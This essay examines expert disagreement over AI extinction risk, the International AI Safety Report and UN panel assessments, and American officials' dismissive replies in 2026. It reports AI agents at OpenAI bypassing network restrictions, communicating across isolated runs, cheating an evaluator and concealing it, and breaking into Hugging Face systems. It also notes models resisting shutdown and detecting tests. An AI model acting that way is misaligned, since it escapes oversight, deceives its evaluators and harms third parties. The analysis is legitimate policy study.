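A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, supports the premise that the field's foundations are unsettled. The CFR asked 350 experts whether only a few actors would still be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, or whether dozens of states and other groups would be able to. They split 46% to 54%, with few in the middle. The CFR attributes the split to incompatible views of how AI progresses, a question that a mature field would probably have settled. Some experts expect that better results will always need more data and computing power, while others expect breakthroughs that make advanced models small and cheap.

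The field's immaturity is a limited argument for alarm, though, and the supplement itself says that disagreement does not prove its thesis. If nobody understands these systems, a forecast of near-certain doom is as hard to justify as LeCun's estimate of zero. The supplement's comparison with the Manhattan Project is also a little unfair. It says that practically every scientist there would have seen a substantial risk of global catastrophe in a thermonuclear war. But those scientists would have been agreeing about the effects of such a war, and physicists had no special knowledge of whether one would happen. AI researchers might agree just as readily that a hostile superintelligence would be catastrophic.

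Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people and how often it would develop dangerous goals, but also about how hard it would be to kill every human being and how well society would respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan base most of their case on that last point. A better science of neural networks could settle whether AI systems tend to acquire dangerous goals, but not how quickly governments and companies would react if they did.

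## What do the official scientific assessments say about losing control of AI?

Two bodies review the scientific evidence on AI for ministers, who are unlikely to read surveys of researchers themselves. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa. The extinction warning is largely about losing control of AI, so what the two bodies write about loss of control is the closest governments have to an official scientific view of that warning.

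### Four texts in twenty months

The series began in May 2024 with an interim version, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, prepared for a summit in Seoul. Eight months later, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio told the Guardian at the time that an AI system unable to plan far ahead could hardly escape human control, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*.

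In the second edition, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of a future one were uncertain.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The report covers topics from farming to child safety, and its summary includes a warning about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision. In September the panel added a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a single event in which agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

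| Date | Source | Wording on loss of control | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Bengio | Opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", from implausible to likely | Experts |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Current systems lack the capabilities; likelihood, nature and timing uncertain | AI systems of the day |
| July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Safety methods |
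| September 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet"; no estimate of probability or timing | An event |

The four texts describe different things and don't all mean the same thing by loss of control, though their wording seems to grow more alarmed. The Safety Report uses the term for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. If a company struggled for a day to shut down one of its agents, the incident might meet the UN panel's definition but would not meet the Safety Report's. The July report also refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents". The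 UN panel is therefore firmer partly because it is making a smaller claim.

The statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" is true if the chance of disobedience is anything above zero, so a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% could sign it as easily as one who puts it at 50%. The panel makes stronger claims in the neighboring sentences. It writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. It also writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. A government can learn from this which way the risk is moving, but not how large it is. In the executive summary, the panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention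 extinction.

### Who controls the words

Governments have less influence over the Safety Report than its origins suggest. They nominate the members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) chose the members, several of whom were serving officials, including one from the US Department of Commerce. The United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues note that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content.

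Subject specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry then read a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so the developers of the most advanced systems could comment on an assessment of those systems' dangers. The writers considered all the comments and decided which to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

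People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI contributed to both editions. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, were senior advisers to both. Narayanan's co-authors Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in the writing group both times. Yann LeCun, the most dismissive of the well-known skeptics, was neither a writer nor a senior adviser for either edition. Still, anything the group wrote about loss of control had to be tolerable to people with very different expectations.

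The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members for three years. They come from all the UN's regions and from fields including machine learning, ethics, and the study of children and media. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings. UN staff help with drafting but answer to the panel on substance.

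The General Assembly requires the panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and to leave out military uses of AI. The military exclusion matters because fear of a rival's military AI is one of the main reasons a state might refuse restraint. The panel can therefore describe the danger that AI poses to everyone, but it cannot assess the military competition that might make the danger worse.

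The panel also worked fast. Its members first met in March 2026 and published in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They describe the result as a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. A single member therefore can't veto a sentence, so the panel can write somewhat more firmly than a rule of unanimity would allow. But readers can't tell which sentences all 40 members accept and which ones several of them disliked. A diplomat who quotes the warning about AI agents can't show that it has more support than the paragraph on agricultural forecasting. Unlike the UN's climate panel, the panel also has no fixed vocabulary for expressing confidence.

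### From disagreement to a hedged finding

Suppose a drafting group is split evenly between people who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and people who put it at 20%. These were the final median estimates of the skeptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Half the group would object to calling the risk negligible, and the other half would object to calling it substantial. Everyone could accept a statement that expert opinion varies, because that is a fact about experts, or a statement that nobody can guarantee safety. Both are hedged findings, which are accurate but don't commit the group to any view of how likely the danger is.

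The two bodies' rules make it easy to report the dispute without judging it. Both bodies synthesize existing research, so neither has to produce a judgement of its own. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus, so a sentence reporting a dispute fulfills it. The rule against recommendations also removes a reason to estimate the risk. A body that had to advise for or against a halt in AI development would need to decide whether the risk was large enough to justify a halt, and it could not do that without at least a rough probability. This explanation is an inference from the rules, since the UN report does not record who objected to which sentence.

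Hedging is avoidable under the rules, though. Economists disagree about AI's effect on growth at least as openly as computer scientists disagree about extinction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that economists' forecasts differ by about a factor of ten, but it still reports them. It includes a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median forecast was that American productivity would grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030. Comparable surveys exist for extinction, including the one by Katja Grace and her colleagues. The panel could have reported their results and their faults without its members having to agree on an estimate.

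The panel may have had good reasons not to give a number here. Surveys about extinction have serious weaknesses, while statisticians can eventually measure productivity. But disagreement among experts can't fully explain the omission, because the panel gave numbers on economic questions where experts also disagreed.

The panel also follows the ban on recommendations only loosely. It calls agentic AI "a step change that demands action" and writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must ensure that society does not build systems capable of catastrophic harm. A reader could fairly take that as a recommendation. So the panel could agree that governments should act while leaving open how likely a catastrophe is. This makes sense if most of the measures it had in mind impose little burden, as incident reporting does, because people with very different estimates can support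 them.

Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 drew up a list of research priorities for AI safety, known as the Singapore Consensus. A new edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), followed in July. It covers how to control and evaluate highly capable systems, monitor AI across society, and respond to incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent access only to what its task requires) and interruptibility (being able to stop it partway).

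People can agree that engineers should be able to interrupt an AI agent without estimating the chance of extinction. A skeptic can support research on this because unreliable agents are bad products, and a worried researcher can support it because they might be lethal. This agreement is useful, and it suggests that the field is less divided about what to work on than about what will happen. But it gives little help to a government deciding whether to restrain development, because people who agree about which problems need solving can still disagree about whether companies should stop until someone solves them.

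### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel concentrates on the danger of waiting, because evidence about AI lags behind the technology.

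A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that acting now costs *c* and prevents a catastrophe whose cost is *L*. A government that waits will pay *c* later if the danger proves real, except that there is some chance, *q*, that the proof comes too late to help. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, waiting is the cheaper choice as long as

*p* × (*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *c*) < *c*.

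Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, which costs *c*, and *p* is 5%. If there is a 10% chance that proof will come too late, the expected cost of waiting is about 0.55 times *c*, so the government should wait. If that chance is 50%, the expected cost is about 2.5 times *c*, so it should act now. The estimate of the danger is the same in both cases, but the government should act sooner in the second because it can expect less warning.

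When the panel writes that evidence may arrive too late, it is making a claim about *q*, which gives even people who disagree about *p* a reason to act sooner. But that reason is not sufficient. With *p* at 0.12%, the skeptics' median, waiting would still be much better than acting early in this example, even with a 50% chance of learning too late. Governments can therefore accept everything the panel writes about the evidence dilemma and still disagree about what to do. The model also treats *c* as fixed, although a measure that governments adopt early, before they know much, may turn out to be the wrong one.

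Evidence in these reports goes out of date quickly. Work on the first edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it went to print, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking people to read the risk assessments with those results in mind, and admitted he had thought AI would not soon be able to do one of the tests. He had no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks from the model.

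The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase per year. A statement about what "current systems" cannot do may be out of date before the next annual edition appears. The February 2026 judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control was tested in this way within months.

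### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, whose tests the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had picked as a possible way to narrow their disagreement.

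Bengio said in the press release that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said this incident combined all three "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel accepts that the obvious lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, better security might not be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

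The panel could report that agents bypassed their restrictions without its members first agreeing on a probability, and outsiders can check that statement against the companies' records. The panel could also explain how greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide its actions. The incident partly meets the skeptics' demand to see a system do something dangerous first.

But experts can agree about what happened and still disagree about what it means. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaving the rules weak. They think calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its product. They also object that the panel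 treats the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed motives, for example when it says agents "willingly" risked their own reward for the benefit of the group.

Their complaint about language is fair, though the panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for behavior. It matters less than they suggest. A person whose systems an AI agent has broken into has the same problem whether or not the agent had a motive, and so does an engineer who has to stop it. Tucker and colleagues are on firmer ground when they ask what the incident adds to the case for catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

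odds after = odds before × P(incident if AI is dangerous) / P(incident if it is not).

Someone who thinks careless companies would have produced such an incident anyway will consider it about equally likely whether or not AI is catastrophically dangerous, and will hardly change their mind. Among people who think the incident is twice as likely if AI is catastrophically dangerous, someone who started at 5% will move to about 9.5%, and someone who started at 0.12% will move to 0.24%. The incident should worry all of them a little more, but they will still disagree.

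The panel gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Tucker and colleagues quote it as writing that some experts find extinction plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. This is close to what Bengio wrote in January 2025. Twenty months and one serious incident later, the panel could write much more firmly about what AI agents do, but not about whether they might end humanity.

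The incident does not strictly refute the February 2026 judgement, because the Safety Report defines a loss of control as one that leaves no clear way to regain it, and people stopped the agents at OpenAI. But the judgement predates the incident, which matters when it is quoted as a description of current systems. In September the panel wrote that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control today, let alone more capable ones.

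### Honest uncertainty or an excuse to wait

Much of the hedging is accurate. Nobody has observed a severe loss of control, and the estimates of well-informed people who have argued about it for weeks still differ by a factor of more than 100. If either body had announced a 10% risk of extinction, it would have claimed knowledge that its members don't have. It would probably also have lost some of those members, and its other findings would have been easier to dismiss without such a broad membership. The cautious wording has also held up fairly well. The statement that opinion varies is as true as it was in 2025, whereas the February judgement about current systems, which was reassuring and among the firmer statements in these texts, was out of date within six months.

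Whatever one thinks of the danger itself, the critics of hedging are right that an accurate sentence can still be uninformative. "Some experts consider it implausible and some consider it likely" would be true whether 2% or 90% of experts were worried. Officials who read it can't tell whether the worry is fringe or common, and those who would rather do nothing can quote it truthfully in their defense. Grace's survey shows how many researchers take the danger seriously. An assessment that included its figures, with a warning about their reliability, would have been just as accurate and harder to dismiss.

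The UN panel seems to have expected that its caution would be misused. Its press release says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The release also raises the possibility that keeping AI safe is becoming a question of "collective security" and not only of how companies run themselves, which is closer to the language of threat than anything in the July report. Two days later, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already read the hedged July report as a call for urgency, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

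A hedged finding can favor action or delay, depending largely on who bears the burden of proof. The panel compares AI unfavorably with the drug and aircraft industries, where independent experts test products for safety. A drug regulator who found "no scientific guarantees" that a medicine would behave as intended, and no reliable way to control its effects, would keep it off the market until the manufacturer had better evidence. AI companies can mostly release a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous, so the same finding about an AI system changes little.

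Tucker and colleagues would hold companies liable for the damage they cause, which requires no estimate of the risk and no position on extinction. That would work reasonably well for a break-in at Hugging Face. For larger harms, the panel notes that courts would have to establish what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and that the losses might exceed what any firm could pay. Courts also award damages after the harm has occurred, so nobody could sue over an extinction.

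## What reasons do governments give when they reject extinction warnings?

A government reluctant to act could truthfully quote parts of the official assessments in its defense, such as Bengio's remark that expert opinion on losing control of AI varies greatly. If governments use scientific disagreement as a pretext, we should expect officials who reject an extinction warning to quote such remarks, or at least to name scientists who reject the warning. In September 2026, American officials had to answer several such warnings within a few days, and in the replies the press reported, they neither quoted such remarks nor named any such scientists.

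### The September warnings

In the week of September 7, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that the developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the decade is out. His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

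*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that better-known researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk because of recent progress. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance was "not unreasonable".

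On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) gives his two main reasons as AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a warning about loss of control, well short of extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Demis Hassabis also supported a slowdown.

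AI researchers as a whole still disagreed, and surveys of them still show a very wide range of views. But most of the people in charge of the leading American systems were now publicly on one side, so it was harder to present the warning as a fringe view. If visible disagreement had allowed the administration to reject extinction warnings, its position should have softened. On September 13 President Trump did acknowledge a need for some regulation (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*), but the next day he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

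### Seven replies

The table sorts the main replies of that month by the reasons the officials gave.

| Date | Official | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Trump, to reporters | The United States must not lose its lead over China |
| September 10 | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | People fear change; the free market and cooperation between industry and government can reduce the harms |
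| September 14 | Trump, in a series of posts | The race with China; economic growth; a conspiracy and suspicious executives; existing legal powers and a strong president are enough |
| September 14 | Trump, by telephone to a technology conference | Fear of an AI takeover is a hoax, and the alarm is excessive |
| By September 15 | Vice President JD Vance, to reporters | Companies that beg for regulation may have a hidden purpose |
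| By September 16 | Vance, on a podcast | Companies should stop building dangerous systems or supply defenses; world government is the wrong answer |
| September 21 | Trump, in a post | The race with China; economic growth; the same people gave false warnings about the climate; law enforcement can step in |

Officials mention the race with China in three of these seven statements and economic growth in two. In three statements, they attack the record or motives of the people giving the warning. In three, including some of the same ones, they claim that markets, the law or the president can already deal with any danger. None of the officials says that scientists disagree.

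Asked on September 10 whether he had any concerns about extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about being "put in a very bad position" if America failed to win (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The word "hoax" comes from his posts of September 14, which ABC News quotes. He also claimed that day that the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). In other posts he called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*) and told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

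Trump came closest to citing a dissenting expert when he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking on stage in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience "the robots will not be taking over", and ABC News reports that the two men agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows a great deal about computing and has long called the risks overblown, but he would also lose chip sales in a slowdown, and Trump did not present Huang's opinion as a scientific finding. Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng would have been a better expert to cite, but no official in these reports mentions either.

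Seven statements by three men from one administration are a small sample. Reporters also tend to quote the most striking lines, so they may have left out an official's mention of a skeptical scientist. Still, if disagreement among scientists were the administration's main public excuse, it would probably appear in at least one of these reports.

A likely explanation is that disagreement is a poor excuse for rejecting the warnings. An official who says that scientists disagree admits that some qualified people think AI could kill everyone, which raises the question of what the government is doing in case they are right. Even a 1% chance would justify cheap precautions. An official can avoid both the admission and any discussion of probabilities by calling the danger a hoax.

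Trump's comparison with climate change also suggests that scientific agreement would not have stopped him from rejecting the warnings. On September 21 he wrote that "the same people" who had predicted death from global warming were now predicting it from AI. He also claimed in that post that the planet was cooling, which NASA, under his own administration, refutes, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) points out. He used the same word for both warnings, even though climate scientists agree that the planet is warming and AI researchers disagree about extinction.

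In the same post, Trump wrote that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. That forecast is also contested, since economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by about a factor of ten. He treated the benefit as certain and the danger as invented, though both are disputed. This double standard suggests that the government did not reach its decision by weighing the evidence, but it does not show that scientific dissent helped Trump make or defend that decision.

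### A case in which the evidence did come up

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It provided for safety testing of the most advanced models and legal liability if they caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He sought advice on better rules from a group that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. A year later, after the group had reported, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

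Scientific dissent plausibly influenced the governor's veto. He cited the weakness of the evidence, appointed one of the dissenters to advise him, and accepted a less demanding measure after refusing a stricter one. But he also opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many of them had lobbied against the bill, and he might have vetoed it without any help from skeptical scientists. The case suggests that citing uncertainty is most useful to a politician when flat denial would be hard to defend, as it would have been here, with a public that largely accepts science and a legislature that had already voted for action.

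### What officials wrote before the warnings

The discourse study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells covers an earlier period and a wider range of American institutions than the September replies. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They added statements by scientific groups and influential individuals, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*, for a total of 25 texts. They sorted passages using 30 codes, then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They had based most of the codes on securitization theory and added the rest after a first reading.

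Passages coded "catastrophic" were also coded "control" more often (41 times) than "security" (29 times), although the researchers had applied the security code about twice as often as the control code overall. "Militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". In these texts, writers who discussed military AI wrote about opponents, and the possibility of a catastrophe for everyone came up elsewhere. This fits Sears's picture of two competing accounts of security that use different vocabularies and rarely appear together.

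Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's job largely determines its language. Defense bodies look for adversaries, while administrative departments treat dangers as things to manage. They also considered whether the president's party mattered, since most of the threat-centered documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-centered ones from Biden's, but they had too few documents to tell. The September replies don't settle whether institution or party matters more. Trump talked about a rival, as he had before. But Michael, a defense official, spoke of fear and free markets in his reported remarks, although the researchers' theory predicts that he would talk about China.

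They found that even the press articles that rejected talk of extinction described AI as a global risk that called for firm regulation. A government that cited such articles to justify inaction would have to leave out their support for regulation.

The study covers only one country, draws its press texts from only two outlets, and stops before the events of 2025 and 2026. It includes only documents that already linked AI to security or risk, so it leaves out officials who ignored the subject. A long report can also dominate the counts. More important here, none of the nine most frequent codes covers uncertainty or expert disagreement, so the study shows what officials talked about but not how often they gave scientific doubt as a reason.

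### Suspicion without a scientific dispute

Several of the September replies were about the people giving the warning. Vance told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" to see AI companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

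An accusation of this kind can discredit a warning without disputing the science. By Bayes' rule, how much a warning should change a listener's belief depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 5%, and thinks a candid insider would have an 80% chance of speaking out if it were real and a 20% chance if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to about 17%. Now suppose somebody persuades the listener that the insider profits from alarm and would have had an 80% chance of speaking out in either case. The warning then gives the listener no reason to move from 5%, even though the listener has learned nothing new about AI and has heard no scientist dissent.

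The same calculation explains why people who give warnings try to show that they lose something by doing so. Coxon said that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it less likely that he would have spoken without believing what he said, though he could still be wrong. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's executives, whose company was planning to sell shares to the public.

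Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He treated the request as grounds for suspicion, though asking for rules that would hurt your own company would normally suggest sincerity. A more coherent suspicion is that safety rules would burden small competitors and open-source developers more than the established companies, and so protect the companies that ask for them. Economists call this regulatory capture. But it requires the rules to benefit those companies, so it can't be true if the rules would ruin them, as Trump claimed.

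Vance withdrew the accusation of regulatory capture, at least for Amodei. On the podcast he said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and that this was "not about regulatory capture", as quoted in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He still rejected the request. If the companies were building Frankenstein, he said, they should stop, or else give other firms the tools to defend themselves. This reply is better than the accusation because it would hold even if the warning were sincere and true. But it overlooks why the executives went to the government. A company that stops alone loses its position to a competitor, and Altman had asked for help with that problem.

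People who have no sympathy for the administration also accuse the industry of spreading alarm for its own benefit. In October, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In his view, companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and they are flattered by the idea that their product could end the world. He thinks they have told the story so successfully that they now seem to believe it, so his criticism does not require that anyone is lying. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives grow rich.

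Ball is right that working on a technology doesn't make someone an authority on the end of civilization. He says less about people outside the industry who share the fear, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio, who works at a university. Researchers were also describing the danger decades before companies had anything to sell, which is hard to explain if companies invented it to sell their products. Veiga mentions Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

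Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, make a more academic case for distrust. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that depend on consciousness. They conclude that such work distracts regulators from harms that AI already causes. Their search ended in September 2024, so the review doesn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also covers journal articles, whereas much of the technical work on AI safety appears at conferences and in company reports. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also say that concern about extinction had reached the center of American policymaking through Musk's alliance with Trump and Vance's ties to technology investors. By September 2026 Trump was calling that concern a hoax, so access to him had evidently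 not made him accept it.

Doubt about AI risk could also be self-interested. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies could one day promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as other industries had done with tobacco and climate change. He thought most skepticism in 2018 was honest, but he expected such a campaign to succeed because the subject is inherently uncertain and a company would have plenty of genuine skeptics to choose from.

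Part of this has come true. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) contends that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the "psyop" story for their own financial and political reasons. He grants that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. Baum's argument implies that the developers of advanced AI would pay to spread doubt, but in September the heads of those companies were giving warnings, while a chipmaker, investors and the White House offered reassurance. The campaign Johnston describes also makes little use of the skeptical scientists Baum thought so valuable, and instead tells people to look at the money behind the warnings.

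Most voters do not seem to have accepted the accusation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. "Moderate risk" is vague, and people can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity without being willing to give anything up to prevent it. But these figures count against the idea that the government holds back because expert disagreement has reassured the public.

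### Governments that accepted the language of catastrophe

Other governments had used much stronger language years earlier, when scientists were at least as divided. Bareis and colleagues note that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit that also led to the International AI Safety Report. The signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named problems of control among the causes.

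LeCun and others had already publicly rejected the extinction warning by then, but 28 governments still endorsed a milder version of it. The declaration does not mention extinction, and it commits governments to little more than research, cooperation and further meetings. Its wording might have been stronger if scientists had agreed, though governments that wanted to protect their own AI industries had another reason to keep it mild.

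The American position then changed, and the timing suggests that this had more to do with the new president than with the science. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. In February his government refused to sign the closing statement of a summit in Paris, where Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign, saying the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. Scientists had not become more skeptical in the meantime, and Bengio had just warned readers of his first full report that AI was advancing faster than the text assumed.

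American officials changed their position again in spring 2026. Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was too good at hacking to release widely. According to an NPR report carried by WLRN (2026), officials used words like "safety" for the first time, and Trump said in an interview that there should be regulation. PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports that on May 21 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony because he feared it would dull America's edge. Fortune (2026) attributed the postponement to lobbying by technology billionaires, and reported that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order. Trump issued an order in June.

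The prospect of AI-assisted attacks on banks prompted the first of these moves, and the second followed pressure from people with an interest in the outcome. Neither followed a change in scientists' views on extinction. A company could demonstrate what Mythos could do, so officials could understand why it mattered without trusting anyone's forecast. A working attack can also persuade people who are suspicious of Anthropic and discount everything its staff say.

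China has described AI as a problem for everyone, but has also singled out American AI as a problem for China. Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 of the need to keep AI from evading human control. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that two months later his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and drew attention to the hacking abilities of American models. There is no sign that Chinese scientists changed their minds about AI between July and September.

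Even Trump's government soon took some steps toward cooperation. Xi visited Washington later in September, and the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks recorded this.

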